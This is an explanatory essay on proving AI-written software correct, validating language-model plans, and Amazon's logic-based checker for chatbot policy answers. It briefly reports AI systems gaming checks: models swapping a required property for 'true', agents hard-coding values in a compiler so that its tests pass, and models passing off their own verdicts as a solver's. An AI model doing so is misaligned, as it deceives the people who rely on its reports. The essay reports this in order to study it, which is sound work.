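The philosopher James Fetzer used this last point to attack program verification in general in his article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in Communications of the ACM in 1988. He argued that a proof concerns abstract objects and can establish that a program produces a certain output if a machine follows certain rules. But a running program is a physical process in a particular computer, and only observation can settle whether that computer follows the rules. Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee how a program will perform, even in principle.

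Ten specialists in verification replied with a furious letter to the journal. They described verification as a way to gain confidence by applying mathematics, and denied that it aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that the same gap between a model and the physical world exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and has to check separately whether the steel matches it.

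Fetzer was right about what a proof can establish, but the 1988 conclusion is a weak argument against verification in practice. Every method of predicting what a machine will do depends on assumptions about the machine. A proof reduces these to a short list that many programs share, so an error in one of them affects many people and is more likely to be found. Every Lean program, for example, depends on Lean's runtime being correct. Someone trying to break a compression library found the overflow in that runtime with a weekend of testing.

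The length of the list also depends on what the proof describes. Lean-zip's theorem is about Lean functions, so its users must trust the compiler and the runtime as well as the processor. With a proof about the final machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler or the runtime.

### Proofs about compiled code

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, from a project with the company Theorem. The project's system, OSS-Verify, takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that many open-source projects already maintain to pass random data to their libraries. OSS-Verify compiles the harness and library into one file of machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and generates a theorem that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64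 megabytes, with no memory error and no failed internal check. Claude then has to prove the theorem in Rocq. If it finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes could trigger. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large. The single file includes all the supporting code the program uses, so an overflow like the one in Lean's runtime would have blocked the proof if the harness could reach it. Users still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux, and most run these libraries on other processors, in versions the proofs don't directly describe.

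Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls the library in one fixed order. Their example is a library that lets a program read data in pieces but limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the bytes that remain. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second request should return the remaining 24 bytes, but the library reads 40, including 16 from beyond the end. A harness that reads only once can't trigger this error, so OSS-Verify can correctly prove that the harness doesn't crash even though the library is faulty.

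The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have such a gap. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly, but it would be much harder to find because it must account for arbitrarily long sequences and all the state the library keeps between calls. The researchers have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries and invited others to prove them.

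Some specifications come from published standards. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also used AI to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. A program that only copied its input would fail that specification.

A specification can also leave out something important. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that computes correct results but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. A proof that the outputs are correct doesn't rule this out, so the specification needs a separate requirement about timing.

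### How often AI produces verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often language models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. They tested the models in Lean and in Dafny and Verus, whose tools find much of a proof automatically. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

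The researchers also read a random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that an AI system had translated badly from another language. In these cases the proof was valid, but the task was no longer the intended one. The researchers' software blocked more direct attempts to cheat by some models, such as replacing the required property with "true".

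Progress since then has been fast. VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, was part of that benchmark, and *Eureka* (2026) compares later results on it:

| Systems tested on VERINA | Tasks proved |
|---|---|
| Nine general-purpose models combined, 2025 | 25% |
| General-purpose models, up to 128 attempts each | 11–20% |
| Provers trained for mathematics | 16–24% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, trained to verify code | 69% |
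| Agents that revise their work after feedback from Lean | 85–100% |

The first row comes from Bursuc and colleagues. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because computing budgets and versions of Lean differ, and Goedel-Code-Prover receives a finished program written by another model. Aleph Prover, the agent that scored 100%, may also have refuted some tasks instead of proving them. But the gap between the agents and everything else is too large for these differences to explain easily. Lean's error messages show where a proof fails, and the agents make good use of them.

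These tasks are short, but verified software in real use has many parts that must fit together. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. A specification may be unproved because the agent didn't find a proof or because the program violates it.

Companies already use such proofs for selected components. Amazon verified Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean FRO's history of the project, Microsoft Research described the verification of production algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, in July 2026. Microsoft's team uses Aeneas, which also connects Breitner's Rust kernel to Lean. Cryptography suits this approach because the algorithms are compact and have precise published definitions.

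### What the proofs cost

Before language models could write proofs, verification took so much work that only a few projects did it. Lim and colleagues estimate that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The CompCert compiler's proofs are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a modern compression format, that the programmer Adam Langley wrote in Lean in July 2026. One of its functions builds a table that the decoder uses to jump from one entry to the next. The format's official description supplies three sample tables for testing. Langley had language models prove four properties of every table the function can build: it has the right size, each symbol has the right number of entries,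 the decoder never jumps outside the table, and, for each symbol, exactly one entry leads to each possible next entry. The proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite part of his code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one.

Proofs about large programs are still very long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read those lines, but an AI system has to produce them and a computer has to check them.

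Specifications have not become easier to write at the same rate. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need expert attention, but Lim and colleagues, who are academics, reached the same conclusion.

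### A rewrite that mostly relied on tests

Most large AI-written programs have no correctness proof. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days and that the computation cost about $165,000 at list prices. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others reviewing it. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

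He merged the new version once it had passed Bun's full test suite on six platforms. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026) found the Rust version in a copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so it was already running on a very large number of computers.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or breakages of things that had worked before. In one case, Claude translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost the same. Rust removes such checks from the released version, and this one contained a step the program needed, so only the development version worked. In another case, Claude left in a placeholder that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some users' projects came near the lower limit, though evidently no test had. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions.

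A passed test shows that the program gave the expected result on one input. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. If testers draw their inputs at random from real use, a million passes in a row suggest a failure rate below about three in a million. But programmers wrote Bun's tests for situations they had thought of, so Sumner could learn little from them about situations nobody had considered.

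Tests are also easier to pass by accident or by cheating when an AI system works towards them. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks. It can compile Linux, but he says it contains hard-coded values only to pass its tests. He argues that nobody can game a proof in this way, because a proof covers all inputs. This is true of the property in the specification, but if the specification is too weak, a program can still meet it without working as intended.

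A test runs the program on a real computer, so it can reveal faults in the compiler, runtime or hardware that a proof assumes are absent. Gopinathan found the overflow in Lean this way.

Rust's compiler gave the Rust port one more safeguard, which works more like a proof than a test. The compiler applies fixed rules that prevent a program from using memory after releasing it, a frequent cause of crashes in the old version. The rules don't fully protect the sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

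A full proof would have needed a specification for all of Bun, which no one has written. The old Zig program could have served as the specification instead, with a theorem that the Rust version always behaves the same way. Such a proof would have exposed the 19 regressions, but it would also have required the Rust version to reproduce the old one's mistakes, including 128 bugs that the Rust version has since fixed.

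## Plans written by language models and tested by a validator

A proof that Bun's Rust version behaves like the old one would have to cover every program anyone might run on it. A plan is much easier to check because it starts from one known situation. A checker can go through the steps in order, test whether each is allowed, and work out the situation after the last one.

### A problem with three blocks

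Suppose a robot arm has to rearrange three blocks. Block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The arm has four actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that describe what it changes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X, and X is no longer on the table |
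| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table, and the arm is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X, and X is no longer on Y |

Planning researchers state such problems in a formal language called PDDL. One file defines the actions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A correct plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

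A validator such as VAL simulates the plan from the start state. If a language model leaves out "put down C", the simulated arm is still holding C when the next action, picking up B, requires it to be empty. VAL then rejects the plan at step 2 and reports the failed precondition. If every action is legal, VAL compares the final state with the goal. A plan that ended after stacking B on C would fail this check because A would not be on B.

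Howey, Long and Fox first wrote VAL for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). Anyone who relies on VAL's results must trust the program itself, and it has had bugs. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse a fact about objects named OA and OB with a fact about O and AOB, so it accepted some plans with unmet preconditions. The standard competition problems had never exposed this bug. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a validator of similar speed and proved it correct in Isabelle, though users must still trust the code that reads the files.

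### The LLM-Modulo loop

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed using language models only to generate candidate plans, which several critics then examine. Hard critics, such as VAL, test correctness by fixed rules. Soft critics judge matters like style and may be language models. If a hard critic finds an error, a controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan. The system releases a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

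The loop is a verified pipeline, so its soundness comes from the hard critics. Its completeness depends on the model, because the critics can't approve a plan that the model never proposes. In an early test, the loop solved 82% of blocks problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when researchers disguised the same problems by changing the names.

### Self-criticism and exact checking

Many researchers hoped that a model could check its own answers, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4, then a leading model, on 100 problems of each of four kinds. Two kinds were blocks problems, one with ordinary names and the other with disguised names. In the third, Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In the fourth,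 graph colouring, the solver chooses a colour for each point of a network so that no two connected points match.

In one set-up, GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In another, an exact checker provided the criticism; for the blocks problems, this checker was VAL. In a third, the researchers gave no feedback and repeated the question until the exact checker accepted an answer.

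| Share solved | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | Exact checker names the first error | Same question up to 15 times, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocks, disguised | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |

Self-criticism made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and ended with worse ones. It accepted only 6.5% of wrong colourings. On ordinary blocks problems, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones. By the formula for imperfect checks, a plan's chance of being correct rises from 40% to about 75% when such a critic accepts it.

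Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came mostly from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. The results on ordinary blocks problems don't fit the claim about feedback well. GPT-4 solved 87 of these problems when VAL named the first error, but 60 when it was told only that its plan was wrong.

### What frontier models can do alone

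Those experiments are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks. Its latest version covers models from 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the result. For comparison, three classical planners, which use fixed algorithms to search for a plan, had up to 30 minutes per problem.

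| System | Problems solved, of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Best classical planner (Scorpion Maidu) | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems after the researchers replaced every name with a random string. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, so training on similar problems may have helped. But it also solved almost as many problems as before in the four domains it never recognised.

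The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, but their plans still need a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a validator would have needed another way to identify them. Long plans also require very high accuracy at each step. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, but a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would complete only 37% of 1,000-step plans without a mistake.

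Better models mainly reduce the number of retries. If a future model's plans were valid 99.9% of the time, a validator would still catch the one plan in 1,000 that was invalid. Dropping the check would save almost no time, since VAL took less than a second per plan in Abdulaziz and Lammich's tests.

It is easier to argue that the language model is redundant. Anyone who has the PDDL files that VAL needs can also run a classical planner. The planner typically takes seconds on one processor core, while the large models need clusters of graphics processors. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this, and value the loop partly for problems that planners' formal languages can't express.

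Even on PDDL problems, language models and planners have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and the best planner solved 34. The best results from each domain add up to 282 of the 360 problems, so a user who ran Gemini and all three planners, and kept any plan that VAL accepted, would have solved at least that many.

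### The cost of retries

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of attempts E satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

because the first attempt always takes place and, if it fails, the process starts again. The solution is E = 1/p. A model with p = 0.5 needs two attempts on average, and one with p = 0.01 needs 100. If each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, a valid plan costs (g + v)/p on average.

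By this formula, a weak but cheap model can cost less per valid plan than a stronger, more expensive one. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put the cost of 100 problems at $0.02 for the small model GPT-4o-mini and $42.12 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini solved 8.8% of easy blocks problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Ignoring the cost of checking, a valid plan would cost about 0.2 cents from GPT-4o-mini and 43 cents from o1-preview.

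The estimate for the weak model is too optimistic, because its chance of success is not the same for every problem. In Stechly and colleagues' test, GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary blocks problems in one attempt, 68% within 15 attempts and only 72% within 25. If p had been 0.4 for every problem, 15 independent attempts would have solved 99.95%. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 40% within 15 attempts, while the same calculation gives 93%. GPT-4 evidently had almost no chance on many problems, so it was more likely to fail on problems it had already failed once.

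The average success rate can understate how many attempts are needed. If half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average rate is 0.5, which suggests two attempts per problem. The true average is (1/0.9 + 1/0.1)/2, or about 5.6. If p is zero for even one problem, the average is infinite, so a system needs a limit on attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that, in large collections with many very hard problems, each doubling of the number of attempts removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. If every problem had the same fixed p, failures would fall much faster.

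Feedback also makes each attempt depend on earlier ones, but in a useful way. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 110 block-stacking problems that needed at least 20 steps. Alone, it solved 24% of them for $52 in total. With error messages from a checker that accepts only valid plans, it solved 98% within seven rounds, for $139. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, seven attempts would have solved about 85%, so the messages probably helped. The cost per valid plan fell from about $2.00 to $1.29. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, repeated attempts with feedback raised the share solved from 13% to 44%, but the cost per solution rose from about $6.10 to $8.50.

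A model can try again after a failed plan only if nobody has carried out that plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models without special training in reasoning, both writing a whole plan first and working as agents that acted step by step. A single illegal action by an agent ended the task. At best, the models solved 78% of the solvable tasks with whole plans and 40% as agents. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and adding the same model as a critic didn't help. The researchers recommend a sound validator that stops illegal actions before the agent performs them.

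### When no plan exists

No plan can put A on B and B on A at the same time. VAL will reject every plan for this goal, but those rejections don't prove that the goal is impossible. Suppose 90% of a user's problems are solvable, and a model has failed ten times on one of them. If the model solves any solvable problem half the time, with independent attempts, the chance that a plan exists is below 1%. If the model can never solve a fifth of the solvable problems, and solves the rest half the time, the chance is about 64%.

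Language models have been poor at recognising impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible blocks problems. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in only 9% of attempts. Corrêa and colleagues measured only how many valid plans the newer models found, so their results don't show whether those models still have this weakness.

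A claim that no plan exists needs a certificate before it can be trusted. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a checker for such certificates, written and proved correct in Lean. The certificates can be very long. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) points out that short ones cannot always exist unless two classes of problems, NP and PSPACE, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The same paper gives a reason to want certificates from classical planners too, because a leading one sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

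### When a model writes the rules as well

VAL checks a plan against the PDDL files, not against real blocks. Suppose a language model also wrote those files and left out one precondition of "pick up", that nothing is on the block. VAL would then accept this plan for the original problem: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. At the third step, A is at the bottom of a tower with C and B above it, but the faulty rule lets the arm pick it up anyway. In the final state, A is on B, B is on C, and C is on A. Both parts of the goal hold, although no arm could build this circular tower. The plan is also two steps shorter than the correct one, so a planner looking for the shortest plan would choose it instead.

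*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) lists mistakes that language models make in such files. The models leave out effects, or they use two names for one condition, such as "tile-clear" and "tile-free". If one action sets "tile-free" and another requires "tile-clear", legal plans become impossible. Users are likely to notice this mistake because the planner finds no solution.

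A mistake that permits illegal plans is harder to notice. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automatic tests of whether model-written files are well formed and whether a planner can solve the problem. The faulty blocks file would pass both. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds example plans that must work and others that must fail at a given step. One example in which the arm tries to pick up A from under C would expose the missing precondition, but someone who knows how blocks behave has to supply that example.

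Having a model write the PDDL can also lower the share of problems solved. In one comparison in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline that does this lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%, but raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. These figures don't separate mistakes in the PDDL from other failures in the pipeline.

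Kambhampati and colleagues want human experts to review the action rules once per domain, so that every problem in that domain can reuse them. *SokoBench* (2026) followed this approach for Sokoban, with rules that people had written and verified. The language model wrote only the file for each puzzle, which still has to place every box and wall correctly.

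## Amazon's checker for answers about company policy

The rules for moving blocks fit in a four-row table, but companies write their refund, leave and lending rules in prose for people to interpret. In August 2025 Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, released Automated Reasoning checks, a tool that tests what a chatbot tells a customer against a written policy. Language models first translate the policy and the answer into logic. A solver then reaches a verdict by exact logic, using only these translations.

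### One refund question, step by step

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the system works and applies it to Ryanair's refund policy. Nearly all of the researchers work for AWS.

First, a language model splits the document into passages and turns each into variables and rules. Two of the rules from the Ryanair policy amount to this:

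1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

A passenger then asks for a refund because the airline denied him boarding and the flight left without him. The chatbot answers that he is eligible. Three language models separately translate this exchange into facts (the flight operated, the passenger did not travel, the reason was denied boarding) and a conclusion (he is eligible). The solver compares the meanings of the translations, so differences in form don't matter. By default, the system reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three support the claim that these facts lead to this conclusion. AWS gives the example of an interest rate of "5%", which one translation records as 5 and another as 0.05.

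If the translations agree, the solver tests the claim against the rules. It is a satisfiability solver extended to handle numbers, and it can reach four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the rules and the stated facts imply |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The answer must be wrong |
| Valid | The answer must be right |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be right or wrong |

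The verdict on the refund question was Impossible because rule 1 refuses the refund and rule 2 grants it. In the original document, denied boarding is an exception to the general rule, but the exception appears in a later section, and the language model didn't connect the two. The solver has to check for such contradictions first. Any statement follows from a contradiction, as it did from the proof of False in Lean, so without this check the solver could confirm both "yes" and "no".

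A human reviewer can then repair rule 1 by adding the condition that the airline did not deny the passenger boarding. The solver tests the chatbot's answer again by assuming the opposite, that the passenger is not eligible, and searching for a situation that fits this assumption, the facts and the rules. It finds none, because rule 2 makes the passenger eligible under these facts, so the verdict is now Valid.

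Suppose another passenger reaches the gate after it has closed and complains that the staff wouldn't let her board. Airlines normally use "denied boarding" for people who arrived on time, for example when a flight is overbooked, so she isn't owed a refund under either rule. If the chatbot promises her one and all three models translate her complaint as denied boarding, the solver receives the same facts as before and returns Valid. The answer is wrong even though the rules and the proof are correct, because all three models made the same translation error.

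When the translation is right, the solver can catch mistakes that a language model misses. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a park charges $50, with discounts for seniors and the low season, and has a complicated system of credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two Claude models from 2025 judged that answer correct. The solver found that she can visit if she buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the rest in cash, which brings the total with tax to $35.34.

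### Soundness as a measured rate

An and colleagues report that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". In the strict sense, a checker that accepts a single wrong answer isn't sound. They define the word differently:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers checked)

Amazon uses "soundness" to mean a rate measured on a test set. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) also measures soundness by counting false acceptances.

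The denominator includes answers that were right and answers that the checker refused to accept. If a chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, a checker that accepts everything scores 99.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also rewards refusals, so they also report how many right answers the system accepts. They chose the measure because companies running chatbots want to know how often a request will end in a false acceptance. But a customer who has just received an accepted answer needs to know what share of accepted answers are wrong.

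The main test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. The researchers made wrong answers from right ones by removing conditions, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 others. They ran each answer through the checker three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the translated rules.

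| Method | Wrong answers accepted, of 558 | Right answers accepted, of 1,131 | Soundness as defined above | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between a model's responses | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
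| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 | 98.0% | 13.6% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

So even with 99.4% soundness, about one in 18 accepted answers can be wrong. That share depends on the chatbot as well as the checker. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time, and the checker's two acceptance rates stayed the same, then by the acceptance formula only about 0.6% of accepted answers would be wrong.

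These results might change with a real chatbot, because An and colleagues used mechanically generated wrong answers, and they caution that a real chatbot may make other kinds of mistake. Ten false acceptances is also a small number, and seven more would have put the system below its 99% target.

Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, are earlier systems that translate questions into logic. Logic-LM can use several formal languages and revises translations that cause errors. LINC samples several translations from one model, passes each to a theorem prover and takes the majority verdict. Both translate the background rules again for every question, so nobody can review the translation in advance, whereas Amazon's system translates the policy once and reuses that translation.

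LINC had the fewest false acceptances in the test, but it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with five for Amazon's checker. In the first version of Amazon's paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) wrote that existing approaches could not reach 99% soundness, but they had not tested LINC.

AWS's advertising is harder to reconcile with these results. AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right. On the main test this was 42.4%, because the checker failed to accept 85% of the right answers. The advertised figure seems to be the checker's soundness rather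 than its accuracy.

### What the reliability costs

A company that released only accepted answers would have had 11% coverage on this test. With a single translation, coverage would have been 20%. The two extra translations removed 17 of the 27 false acceptances but also almost half of the correct acceptances.

The chatbot can revise an unaccepted answer or pass the question to a person, so An and colleagues don't regard such an answer as a failure. The solver's feedback helps with revision. For a Satisfiable verdict, the solver describes one situation in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong, so the chatbot can add the missing condition. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 9% to 46%.

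The same checker judged the revised answers, so this increase doesn't show that they were right. On the ConditionalQA questions, ten rounds of revision raised the share of accepted answers from 10.5% to 23.6%. A panel of three language-model judges disagreed with about 43% of those acceptances. But the panel had rejected two-thirds of the right answers in the main test, so that figure isn't the checker's error rate. Better evidence comes from 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After the revisions, Amazon's checker accepted an answer to one of them, while the other methods accepted answers to at least nine.

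Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and can't start until the chatbot has finished its answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that customers pay for every check, whatever the verdict. The product only reports its verdicts, so it becomes part of a verified pipeline only if the company's own software withholds the answers that it doesn't accept.

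Reviewing the Ryanair rules took several person-hours. Before the review, the checker accepted 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards it accepted 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. An and colleagues report this as 100% soundness, but with only 18 wrong answers tested, the true false acceptance rate could be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules. Longer documents need much more work. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

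Reviewers also have to describe each variable well enough for a language model to use it correctly. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of an employee who says she has worked somewhere for two years, but the rules measure service in months. If the variable's description doesn't mention the unit, the translation may record 2 months instead of 24.

### Tests by outsiders

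There is little independent evidence about the product. tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025) describes a small trial by a cloud consultancy, which invented a company selling insurance against mythical creatures. The company's policy covers at most 50 zombies per incident. A chatbot said that a client with 51 zombies had no cover. The checker returned Valid for this answer in one run and flagged the translation as ambiguous in another, though tecRacer says the data was the same.

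In another question, a customer keeps five vampires and ten zombies together, and the chatbot says that the basic policy covers them. The checker returned Satisfiable, but the verdict should have been Invalid because the policy covers at most four vampires per household and forbids keeping vampires with zombies. The checker missed the conflict with these two rules, though it did not falsely accept the answer. A handful of questions is too few to estimate the checker's error rate.

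*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same general design on real confidentiality agreements, without Amazon's software. Five language models translated contract passages for the solver Z3, which determined whether a given statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy ranged from 42% with a small Llama model to 74.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 48% for always choosing the most common of the three answers.

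The researchers' breakdown of the errors is consistent with the overall accuracy for three of the five models. For those three, soundness by Amazon's definition would be 87%, 92% and 99%. These systems used one translation where Amazon's uses three, so the lower figures don't contradict Amazon's, but they show how much the result depends on which model translates. Some models added obligations that the contract didn't contain, and the solver then reasoned correctly from them.

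All five models scored higher when they read the logical formulas and gave the verdict themselves, although they were instructed to run the solver. In 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, they presented a verdict as the solver's when running the solver gave a different one. A company that buys such a checker should therefore make sure the verdict comes from the solver itself and not from a model's account of it.

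### An exact solver behind a statistical translator

Suppose a language model translates the relevant policy rules faithfully 98% of the time and the customer's exchange 97% of the time. If these errors are independent, both translations are faithful in about 95% of cases. The solver is exact, but it guarantees a correct verdict only in those cases. In the other 5%, the verdict may still be right by luck, but a better solver wouldn't make that more likely.

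*Prove What You Can* (2026) reports results for translating and solving on several sets of logic problems, and they show the effect of ordinary language. On ProofWriter, whose sentences follow simple templates, every statement the solver declared true was true, and it found 96% of the true statements. On FOLIO, where people wrote the problems in more natural language, 9% of the statements it declared true were not true, and it found only 71% of the true ones.

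In *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 of 3,000 translations by language models were malformed, which is easy to catch because no solver can use them. Of the 1,712 that a solver could read, 692 were right, and the other 1,020 could have led to a wrong verdict without warning. Language models from the Mistral and Phi families, used as judges, accepted at least 96% of the right translations but also about 90% or more of the wrong ones. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists reversing an "if" and a "then" among the typical mistakes. For example, a policy that grants refunds only to people who cancel within a day might become a rule that grants refunds to everyone who cancels within a day.

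Amazon's repeated translations catch some of these mistakes. In the main test, a single translation accepted 4.8% of the wrong answers, and the three-translation version accepted one in 56. If the translations' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only about once in 9,000 cases. The mistakes overlap because language models tend to misread the same phrases. All three translations also rely on the same policy rules, so a mistake in those rules affects each of them.

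*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a different comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed. Passing is therefore useful evidence of a faithful translation, but a model that misreads a sentence the same way twice will also pass.

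### Vague terms, exceptions and false facts

Policies are often vague. Ryanair's, for example, offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether this applies to people who travelled anyway. No solver can settle that, and Bayless and colleagues leave it to someone with the authority to interpret the policy. If a customer's question is vague, such as "Can they take leave?", the system can return the competing translations, and AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends asking the customer what they meant.

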